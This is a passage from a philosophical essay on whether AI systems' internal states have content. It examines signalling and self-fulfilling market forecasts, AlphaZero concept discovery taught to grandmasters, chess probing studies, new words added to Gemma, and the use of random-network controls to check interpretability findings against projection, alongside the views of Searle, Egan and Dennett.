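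### Meaning for the receiver only

Farmers bring in the hay when they see dark clouds. Their reaction is regular and useful, but the clouds are not communicating with them. Someone could argue that in every case in this section, the signal likewise has no content for the system that sent it, even though the receiver gets information from it and may call that information its meaning.

The objection is right about reactions that don't affect the sender, but in Lewis's game the sender's rule depends on the receiver's. If the banks in the toy economy switched to lending after C and holding after A, a system that learns from the results should start to emit C when demand is strong. Clouds, by contrast, would still appear before rain whatever farmers did. Lowe and colleagues' scrambled messages didn't depend on the receiver's response either, since they carried as much information when no receiver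 saw them. An experimenter can therefore test whether a system's signals depend on how others respond by changing the responses and letting the system learn.

A system that has stopped learning would not adapt, so the test has to apply to its training. SmartCredit would fail the test if no bank's decisions had ever influenced its scores. Its scores could still have content from another source, such as the human assessments it learned to match.

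Baggio and Murphy make a version of this objection about language. They think that people, not words, refer to things, and that a model's sentence is true or false only relative to human readers' judgements. They also see a possible problem with this view. If "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only because of how somebody interprets it, each reader can reach a different verdict, and nobody can simply check the model's output for errors. The problem is smaller if a community sets the standard. A reader who takes "Peano" to be the name of a piano maker has misread the sentence, so its meaning doesn't depend on that reader's reaction, even if it does depend on how English speakers generally use the name.

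### Forecasts that make themselves true

Markets raise a further difficulty, because a reaction can bring about the very thing that people take the signal to predict. Suppose that traders read an output as a forecast that an index will rise by f per cent. Without any forecast it would rise by g per cent, and each point in the forecast adds k points because traders buy in advance. The actual rise is

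r = g + k × f.

With g = 2 and k = 0.5, a forecast of 2 per cent produces a rise of 3 per cent, so it is wrong, although it was right about what would have happened without the forecast. A forecast of 4 per cent produces a rise of 4 per cent and is right. With g = 0 and k = 1, every forecast is right. The traders' reading would then come true each time even if the system chose its outputs at random or the outputs were about rainfall.

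So if an index moves as traders thought an output predicted, this is poor evidence that the output meant that, since the index may have moved only because they believed it. Skyrms's measure helps to separate these possibilities, because a signal can carry information about the receiver's acts as well as about the state of the world. If the toy system emits A, B and C equally often, banks lend in half of all rounds but in 80 per cent of those that follow A. A therefore carries log₂ (0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits about lending, all of which could come from the banks' habit of doing what the system seems to want. The signal's information about demand cannot come from this habit if demand is settled before the signal appears.

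One could test this by keeping some outputs secret. Suppose the index rises on half of all days and on 70 per cent of days with a published A. If it also rises on 70 per cent of days when the system produced an A that nobody saw, A tracks something in the economy. If it rises on only 50 per cent of those days, the market's reaction to publication accounts for the whole effect. Publishing signals at random on other days would show how far the market moves in response to the signal alone.

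A defender of the Economic AI might reply that its outputs are advice, not forecasts. On Millikan's theory, the function of an imperative is to get the hearer to comply, so we should expect reactions that fulfil the output. But traders can comply with advice they have misread, and their compliance doesn't make the advice good. In the toy market, agents who obey an A when demand is too weak lose money, even if share prices rise for a while on the news. The lenders' outcomes are therefore better evidence than the index about which conditions A is suited to.

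Even profits and losses can be self-fulfilling in other markets. If depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, the bank may fail, and those who withdrew first will have been right to do so. A signal that detected weak banks could then be right no more often than one that named banks at random. To tell them apart, an experimenter would again need outputs that no depositor had seen.

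## AlphaZero's chess concepts, a study that used all three kinds of evidence

Cappelen and Dever appeal to play, internal games and the reactions of other systems together, but most experiments examine only one of these. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used all three in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's self-play games and internal states for chess concepts that human players lack. Then they tried to teach these concepts, first to a weaker network and then to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

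Probes had already found many familiar concepts in AlphaZero, even though it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training favoured human-like play, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* points out. But a probe can only find a property that somebody has thought to label. Schut and colleagues needed a method that works without labels, so they used AlphaZero's tree search.

### From rejected lines to a concept vector

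They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The gap is small (the stronger version would take about 61 per cent of the points in a match), so these disagreements should involve things AlphaZero learned late in training. In each position they ran the search and compared the chosen line of play with lines the search had explored and rejected.

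They assumed that some concept, such as the activity of White's pieces, is more present in the chosen line, and that a weighted sum of the activations in one layer measures how much of it a position contains. The weights make up the concept vector, v. To find it, they solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J.

z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) is the list after t moves of a rejected line that branches off at move j. T is the length of the lines and J is the latest branching point. The product v · z is the weighted sum, and ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping this total small makes most of the weights zero, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. A vector of zeros would satisfy all these inequalities,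 so a working version must also require a minimum difference between the two sides.

Suppose that a layer has only three activations and the minimum difference is 1. After one move, the activations are (3, 2, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 1) in the rejected one. After two moves, they are (4, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1). The first activation is higher by 2 in the chosen line both times, while the second is higher once and lower once. The smallest vector that meets the minimum difference both times is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the other two activations no weight. A plan can also be good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, and for those cases Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality.

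The two layers that Schut and colleagues searched are much bigger, with 16,384 activations each. One position supplies far fewer inequalities than that, so some vector will almost always satisfy them, and finding one is therefore no evidence of a concept. The vector is more interesting if it also separates chosen from rejected lines in other positions, although some positions in a large collection will pass by chance. They call the positions that pass "prototypes" and use them as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

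Schut and colleagues picked the two layers by counting the independent directions in which the network's activations vary, which they treat as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions and those from grandmasters' games gave 7,857. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The surplus suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games do not, but this could just be positions people rarely reach. Schut and colleagues reply that the raw inputs showed no surplus (728 directions against 730). But that count does not register unusual combinations of pieces, which later layers could respond to.

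### Filters for teachability and novelty

Two filters removed most of the vectors. For the first, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose the latest version that agreed with the finished network on fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to match the finished network's probabilities for each move, minimising the same measure of difference that Andreas and colleagues used to compare listeners' beliefs. They then tested the student on prototypes left out of the training.

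Students trained on prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of puzzles achieved what had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations in self-play. The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

The students trained on prototypes also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was general chess skill. Training another student on the prototypes of a different concept would have been more informative. If that student had done equally well on the first concept's puzzles, the lesson would not have been specific to either concept. The students were also earlier versions of AlphaZero with the same design, and might have learned the same moves with more training, so a network with a different design would have been a harder test.

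The second filter asks how well one can rebuild a vector from the main directions in each set of games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

If the errors are 0.30 and 0.22, the novelty score is 0.08. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score stayed positive however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that remained after the first filter. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

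This filter measures novelty relative to the games people have played, so an idea can pass it even if grandmasters know the idea but avoid it because it looks too risky. The comparison also favours AlphaZero's games, since the vectors come from positions in those games.

Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero uses the vector, which would require an intervention such as amplifying it. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, includes such a test, but only with vectors for strategic themes that people had labelled. The main text of the published article omits it. At best, the test supports the general method of finding vectors. It doesn't show whether any of the newly discovered vectors affects AlphaZero's play. In Harding's terms, there is some evidence that the new vectors carry information, but none that AlphaZero uses them.

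### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player. In the first phase they solved four puzzles per concept without help. In the second they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and in the third they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. Schut and colleagues report 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this counts the first set twice, so each player saw only about 24 to 32 different positions. According to the preprint, the players worked at home, with two hours for each test and one for studying, and a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

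| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published article gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16. The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

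The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and Schut and colleagues call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. There were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and any set of changes that fits those totals has an ordinary standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. A sign test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives even weaker evidence of improvement. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

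The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players of this strength do so anyway. They could have checked for this by also testing each grandmaster on concepts that only the others had studied, or by including positions where the natural move is best. A player who had only learned to expect strange answers would start getting those positions wrong.

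Schut and colleagues present the human study only as a proof of concept. This seems right, because there are few world champions to test, and with four puzzles per concept, one lucky guess raises a score by 25 percentage points.

### A bishop's detour

In one puzzle, White has to develop a bishop, and the grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero would first play it to g5, then retreat to e3 if Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6. Both routes reach the same position with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 after AlphaZero's route.

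The difference matters a few moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, White captures a pawn with the queen, then lets Black take the queen in exchange for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White gives up 9 points and gets 6. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost without that pawn.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White moves the queen to d2, and five moves later sacrifices a pawn on b4, although White's own king is behind it on b1. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as improving one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. Both puzzles start with a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice, but the researchers admit that it may be unclear what the two have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. They also mapped the vector's relations to known concepts and found links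 with space and with recapturing pieces.

The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. Commenting on the second puzzle, the player gave ordinary chess reasons for the queen move: it stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4 and helps to prepare b4. The player found the b4 advance surprising and called it "not natural".

### Whose concept did the players learn?

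The study's results come from three sources, and each has a different gap:

| Source | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Late in training, AlphaZero came to prefer certain lines | Evidence that one concept explains the preference |
| Internal states | A vector separates chosen from rejected lines, and fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones | An intervention on the new vectors |
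| Other learners | A student network and four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing examples | A comparison with learners who had studied other concepts |

AlphaZero had finished training before any grandmaster saw a puzzle, so the grandmasters' responses cannot have helped to give its states content. At most, they are evidence of content the states already had. In this respect the grandmasters differ from the stock indices, which are supposed to help give the Economic AI's states their content.

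Teachability is useful evidence because it requires generalisation. If a vector grouped positions that had nothing in common, studying some of them should not help anyone with the rest. So if the gains are real and specific to the concepts, the puzzles share something that a chess player can learn. But what the player learns may only be related to what the vector represents, since learning either would improve the player's score. For example, the grandmaster may have learned to ask whether a detour could provoke a weak pawn move, while AlphaZero's state represents a more general feature of a position that often makes such detours work.

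The scoring makes it hard to tell these apart. The researchers counted AlphaZero's move as the correct one, so an equally good alternative would have counted as a failure. Agreement with AlphaZero is a sensible measure for attributing content, but it is informative only where the human idea and AlphaZero's would lead to different moves. AlphaZero's mistakes would be the best cases. Someone who learned Go from KataGo's games and came to misjudge large rings as it does would probably have acquired something closer to its content than someone who learned only its good moves. Researchers could also ask the grandmasters to sort a mixed pile of new puzzles by concept, since a grandmaster can solve a puzzle without recognising that it shares a concept with others.

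A failure to learn would be harder to interpret. A vector can fail the teachability filter because it stands for nothing general or because a few examples cannot convey what it stands for. The method therefore selects against the contents that would be most alien. If it found any new contents, they are ones that people do not yet express but might learn to.

### Human concepts in deeper layers

Other researchers have looked for alien content by checking where in a network human concepts stop being readable. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes to detect six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), at four of its 18 layers. The best method was about 80 to 85 per cent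 accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65 per cent accurate by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, "drift toward alien representations".

One explanation for the decline is that later layers prepare the choice of a move and can drop information they no longer need, without replacing it with anything alien. Early layers stay closer to the board, where a theme such as advancing pawns is often visible. The probes are also weak evidence that the information has gone. The most flexible probe, which had access to every activation in a layer, did worst, with 57 to 67 per cent on ordinary positions, while simple linear probes reached 71 to 82 per cent. This suggests that the flexible probe had too few examples to learn from.

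Lomasov and colleagues also tested 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. The probes' accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent, which they interpret as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they had trained these probes on ordinary chess, so the probes may have failed to generalise, rather than the network. Their results also do not show that networks become less human as they get stronger, because they compared layers within one network. Showing that would require comparing different networks or stages of training, as in the earlier finding that AlphaZero's states first approached Stockfish's material count and then moved away from it.

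Other chess networks do not show a simple decline. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report that human themes were still readable in AlphaZero's late layers. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's preferences for most of Stockfish's concepts were volatile in the early layers and followed consistent trends through the middle and late layers.

Litman (2026) found in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that greater use of deep layers can also accompany stronger human-like play. Maia-3 is a network that imitates human players at a skill rating given as an input. Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights, and removed each attention head in turn to measure how much it mattered for a given move. For forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, the average depth of the heads that mattered rose by 0.52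 to 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. Forks are among the first tactics that people learn. Depth increased even for blunders, which the network became less likely to play. Heavy use of deep layers is therefore weak evidence of content alien to humans.

### New words for a model's concepts

If a network has a concept that people lack, people will probably describe it with the nearest word they have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this hides the difference between the network's concept and the human one. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activation roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it a "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded readers that the unit's content probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

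Hewitt and colleagues add such a word to a language model by training only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the model's other weights unchanged. In one experiment, they had Google's model Gemma score several of its own answers to each question. They then trained a new word so that including it in a request made Gemma favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. Gemma later gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested with "extremely" before the new word, and 3.2 to those requested with "extremely not". Gemma had not been trained on the negative phrase, so the new word combined with English to some extent as an ordinary adjective would. The word is a working version of "gloobish" because people can use it to get answers that Gemma rates highly without knowing what those answers have in common.

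In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went further and asked the model, Gemma, what its new words meant. They had trained words for seven properties, such as flattery and brevity. On average, using a word closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. Gemma could often describe a word in English although nobody had trained it on descriptions. To check the descriptions, the researchers had a stronger model summarise them, then used the summaries in requests in place of the words, which closed 83 per cent of the gap.

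Some of the synonyms Gemma offered would mislead a human reader. It suggested "lack" for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request reduced the median answer of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym. A similar substitution would test the grandmasters' explanations. If a player who had seen none of the puzzles solved more of them after reading a grandmaster's explanation of the concept, the explanation would contain something that helps solve them.

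The most alien property in these experiments was being more probable, according to Gemini, than a reference answer. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for this property with a new word, Gemma's answers had it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when they gave Gemma examples in the request. But when they used a different new word, which they had trained to mean "short", the answers had this property 72 per cent of the time. The content of the first word may therefore be closer to brevity than to probability. Hewitt and colleagues reply that when they asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4 per cent were short. However, only 24 per cent of those answers were more probable than the reference.

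## The objection that content is projected onto the system

A sceptic may suspect that every attribution of content to a machine is just a label the observer has chosen. For example, Hewitt and colleagues' new word for probable answers may have meant something closer to "short".

The objection can rest on the claim that people tend to see meaning where there is none, that any content a machine has exists only for its users, or that the computation already accounts for everything a system does. These claims need separate answers, since someone could be wrong about the first and right about the other two.

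### ELIZA and the readiness to see a mind

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, most famously imitating a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the rest into a stock reply. "I am unhappy at work" could produce "How long have you been unhappy at work?" Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

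The psychological objection generalises from such cases:

1. People readily credit a conversational program with understanding even when it has none.
2. Their attributions of content to current systems come from the same readiness.
3. If people would make an attribution whether or not it was true, their making it is no evidence for it.
4. Therefore these attributions give no reason to think that current systems have content.

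The conclusion is modest, because a tendency to project content does not make every attribution of content wrong. People who see faces in clouds are still right about the faces they see in crowds. The second premise is also doubtful for much of the evidence about game-playing networks, since nobody concluded from chatting with Othello-GPT that it represents a board. The objection therefore mainly threatens judgements about language models.

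In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever reject the first premise. They think people are extremely good at detecting minds, with a success rate well over 99 per cent, because people almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. They say ELIZA fooled people only briefly, and mention a vice-president who was typing to it unknowingly. After four of its sentences, the vice-president answered "this is ridiculous" and asked to talk in person. This is an odd case to rely on, since people lose patience with one another too, and the request to talk in person suggests that the vice-president still took ELIZA for a person.

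Many people have talked with language models at length and judged that the models say and believe things. Cappelen and Dever argue that if people are as reliable at detecting this as supposed, their judgments provide a great deal of strong evidence, which we should accept unless something counts against it. They then infer further mental features from these. Whatever understands English questions knows what the words mean, and whatever reliably answers questions knows things and so believes them. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

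They treat these links as evidence, not as definitions, so they don't see Block's conversing lookup table as a problem. Similarly, seeing Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is good evidence that Jones is a murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible.

Seeing someone stand over a body with a knife is almost no evidence of murder on a theatre stage, where actors often do this without having killed anyone. Language models learn to produce text like human writing, so they might well sound as if they had minds whether they did or not. Suppose that people detect a mind in 99 per cent of things that have one and in 1 per cent of things that do not. A positive judgement then multiplies the odds of a mind by 0.99/0.01 = 99. If people would also detect a mind in 90 per cent of mindless systems trained on human writing, the figure for systems trained that way is only 0.99/0.9 =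 1.1. We cannot work out which figure to use for language models from people's success in judging that neighbours have minds and refrigerators do not.

Cappelen and Dever could reply that nothing without a mind could keep up such conversations. That may be true, but it is a claim about what it takes to produce the text, and supporting it would presumably require examining the system. Yet they hold that their answers do not depend on ChatGPT's inner workings. They also point out that people attribute mental states to fictional creatures with very strange bodies, so these attributions are not simply a response to human shape. However, an author decides whether a fictional alien has a mind, so readers' agreement with the author does not show that they can detect minds reliably.

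*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees that the outputs have meaning, but holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. If they are right, examining more chatbot conversations is unlikely to settle the dispute, because both sides have already seen many.

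### Networks with nothing to find

Cappelen and Dever themselves raise a projection objection to research on the insides of networks. A researcher finds the image that activates a unit most strongly, sees a dog's snout in it and concludes that the unit detects snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and "it's we who are labeling" it as a snout. Similarly, if an Argentina-shaped patch of neurons became active whenever someone thought about Aristotle, this would not show that the person was representing Argentina.

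Experimenters can measure this kind of projection by applying their methods to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

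Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language model whose weights they had all replaced with random ones. Several of the main directions in which its activations varied were correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, and it turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different numbers. The activations therefore contained information about sentiment, but it came from the words and not from training.

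Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of components from a very large set, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each component stands for one thing. There are too many components to inspect by hand, so a language model reads the passages that activate a component most and describes what they have in common. To score the description, a language model uses it to judge whether the marked words in new passages activated the component.

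Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. In a control, the researchers replaced each word's input numbers with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and scores in the largest model fell almost to chance. High scores therefore seem to require a network to treat words consistently, but not to have learned anything.

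One component in a random copy was most active for "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something, which shows that a machine can also read too much into another machine.

The trained models did differ from the random copies in the variety of words that activated a component. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if a component responds to a single word and log₂ 8 = 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models, while components in the random copies tended to respond to only one word or a few. Only the trained models had many components that responded to varied words and still fitted their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not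 enough to show that a component reflects learning. Given the differences they found, they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They started with artificial data made from 3,200 known components of widely varying frequency. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which important parts stayed at or near random starting values:

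| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a property from a few components | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most because editing is an intervention, and interventions were supposed to be better evidence than probes. But "near random" can leave a lot of room for learning. In one version, each component's direction could move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stayed at least 0.8. Such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In Gemma-2-2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Some of this version's success may therefore reflect what it learned.

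### Comparing a finding with chance

Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical test that works with any of these methods. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The test used 20 random copies of BERT. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

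With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold. If one random copy matched the trained network, p would rise to 0.095. BERT has twelve layers, and the simplest correction for testing all of them divides the threshold by twelve. No layer could then pass with fewer than 239 random copies. A researcher who tests every layer against 20 copies without a correction risks the same kind of false positive as in the salmon study, though on a smaller scale.

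Méloux and colleagues call this comparison a very low bar. It shows whether training changed what a method finds, which matters if content depends on functions that a state acquired in training, since a random network has no such functions. But like a good probe score, it does not show that the network uses the state.

The experiments support a limited version of the psychological objection. People and language models do find meaning in networks that have learned nothing, so an appealing description is weak evidence of content. This is a reason to ask for controls like those used for probes, but not to dismiss findings that pass them.

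### Searle and content that belongs to the users

Even an attribution that passed every control could be true only from the user's point of view. In 1992 the philosopher John Searle compared three statements about thirst, which Cappelen and Dever quote. "I am thirsty" reports a real state of the speaker. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, because the lawn only behaves as if it wanted something. A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" really does have content, but it gets that content from people who speak French. Applied to machines, the argument goes like this:

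1. Symbols have content only because people use or interpret them in certain ways.
2. The states of a computer are symbols of this kind.
3. Therefore any content they have depends on people, and the machine has none of its own.

This is compatible with the outputs being meaningful. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever also quote, accepts that language models produce meaningful text but doubts that it makes sense to say they understand it.

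Cappelen and Dever reply that human thoughts would fail the same test. Alex can think that quarks come in three colours because she learned a sentence whose meaning other people had already settled. Her perceptions represent what they do because of something else outside her, the evolutionary process that selected her senses for representing such things.

The example of perception does not address Searle's point, because evolution does not interpret anyone's experiences. Content can originate outside a system without depending on an interpreter. But this distinction helps the case for attributing content to the machine, because an automatic training procedure does not interpret anything either.

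The premise that a computer's states are symbols of this kind is true of only some states. Suppose a bank swaps the labels "high risk" and "low risk" on a credit model's display. The meaning of the outputs changes although the network has not, so the labels depend on people, as Searle says. But nobody assigned a meaning to the activations that Leela's network stores for the square of a future rook move. They affected its choice of move before Jenner and colleagues examined them, and renaming them would not change that effect.

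In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) found firm grounds for representation only at a network's inputs and outputs, where people take numbers to stand for things such as height in centimetres. He saw no good evidence that the units in between represent particular aspects of the world. He compared deep networks to a highly simplified model of fluid flow on a grid, which can reproduce large-scale flow but would mislead anyone who read it as a detailed picture of what fluids consist of. Duede's position was a reasonable default. For two networks, however, there is now evidence of the kind he found lacking, from the later interventions on a Sokoban network's path channels and from those on Othello-GPT's squares.

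Searle also held that computation itself depends on an observer. He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the steps of the program. If so, an observer could read any content into any object. But someone who invents such a match afterwards can match only what happened, and can't tell what the wall would have done if a typist had pressed a different key. By contrast, before Li and colleagues changed a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board, they knew which moves should become legal as a result.

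None of this will persuade someone who thinks that real content requires consciousness. For that person, the dispute is about whether the machine is conscious, and the discussion of interpreters is irrelevant.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, accepts that talk of content is useful and denies that it explains anything. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument roughly as follows:

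1. Content helps to explain an ability only if it belongs to the scientific theory itself, and not to the "gloss" that makes the theory easier to follow.
2. It belongs to the theory only if scientists distinguish states partly by their contents, and only if some natural relation, independent of what scientists find convenient, determines those contents.
3. In fact, scientists distinguish states by the mathematical functions they compute, and convenience helps to determine which contents they mention.
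4. Therefore content does not explain anything.

Some brain cells respond to faces, but also to face-like shapes and perhaps to two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a scientist says "face" because faces are what readers care about. This view extends to machines in Eklund's suggestion that talk of an AI's contents may be just a convenient way of speaking.

Heemskerk accepts Egan's conditions and argues that a study of macaques by Chang and Tsao (2017) meets them. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for shape (such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes) and 25 for appearance (such as the texture of the skin). Each cell in effect multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds the results. Suppose a face were described by only two numbers, 2 for shape and 3 for appearance. A cell with weights (1, 0) would respond with 2, and a cell with weights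 (0, 1) would respond with 3. Both cells perform the same operation, so Chang and Tsao distinguish the cells by what they respond to.

One could say that cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk answers that a list of weights does not explain how monkeys recognise faces unless one adds what each number measures. Egan has a better reply, since she already includes reliable links between internal states and the surroundings in the theory, and the example may need only the links between cells and measurements. Heemskerk objects that there are too many such links, because faces occur together with hands, so a state linked to faces is also linked to hands. Content is narrower, because it covers only what a system can detect and what its later parts can recover.

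His example is an imaginary neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. An experimenter with an electrode can tell the colours apart. If every later neuron treats any rate above 50 as 50, the animal cannot use the difference, and the neuron does not represent it. In a neural network, a probe is like the electrode, but what matters is whether the later layers can use the difference.

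Chang and Tsao's evidence falls short of this standard, as Heemskerk partly admits. They showed that researchers could reconstruct a face from the responses of about 200 cells, but only proposed that the brain does something similar. Heemskerk also concedes that "face" was a gloss in their study. The content was a precisely defined arrangement of landmarks, which the paper called "shape". Egan is therefore right about many everyday labels, but a state can have content that its usual label describes badly.

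### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers an answer to Egan and Eklund that does not require content to be an additional part of the mechanism. In a 1991 paper, he argued that a pattern is real if recognising it lets people describe or predict things more efficiently than they could by tracking every detail. One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which simple rules completely determine which squares of a grid are on or off at each step. A "glider" is a group of five squares that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, although the rules do not include gliders. Someone who recognises a glider on an otherwise empty grid can predict that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without applying the rules to every square at each step.

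On this view, a complete description of a network's arithmetic does not make its contents unreal. The view also requires Eklund's sceptic to explain why treating a machine as if it had contents is useful. If treating it this way works across thousands of new positions, something about the machine must explain why.

Cappelen and Dever pose a dilemma for sceptics who say that text prediction fully explains what language models do. If what models do includes understanding questions, the sceptics have conceded that models understand. If it doesn't, they have assumed from the start that models don't understand. But a sceptic can describe the facts neutrally, by saying that models print certain strings after others, and argue that text prediction is enough to explain those facts. Answering this requires showing that attributing content to models lets us predict something about the strings that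 would otherwise be very hard to predict.

Dennett's test may also be too permissive. "Water seeks its own level" is a useful rule that reflects a real pattern, but water does not seek anything. Water never flows towards a place that only seems lower, whereas a person who misreads a map walks in the wrong direction. So a pattern looks more like content when it includes predictable mistakes. KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning stayed high while its ring was doomed, and the adversary could exploit this repeatedly. When Li and colleagues changed a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board, its moves matched the altered board instead of the real one.

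### Predictions the observer did not build in

The description of the "Stark" component came from the passages that activated it most, all of which contained "Stark". A description can correctly predict activations on more passages of that kind and still be wrong. A fairer test would use sentences for which the proposed content and a more mundane alternative predict different activations. If the component stands for authority, "governor" and "owner" should activate it and "Starkville" should not. If it responds to the letters, only "Starkville" should activate it. The researcher should write down these predictions before looking at the activations.

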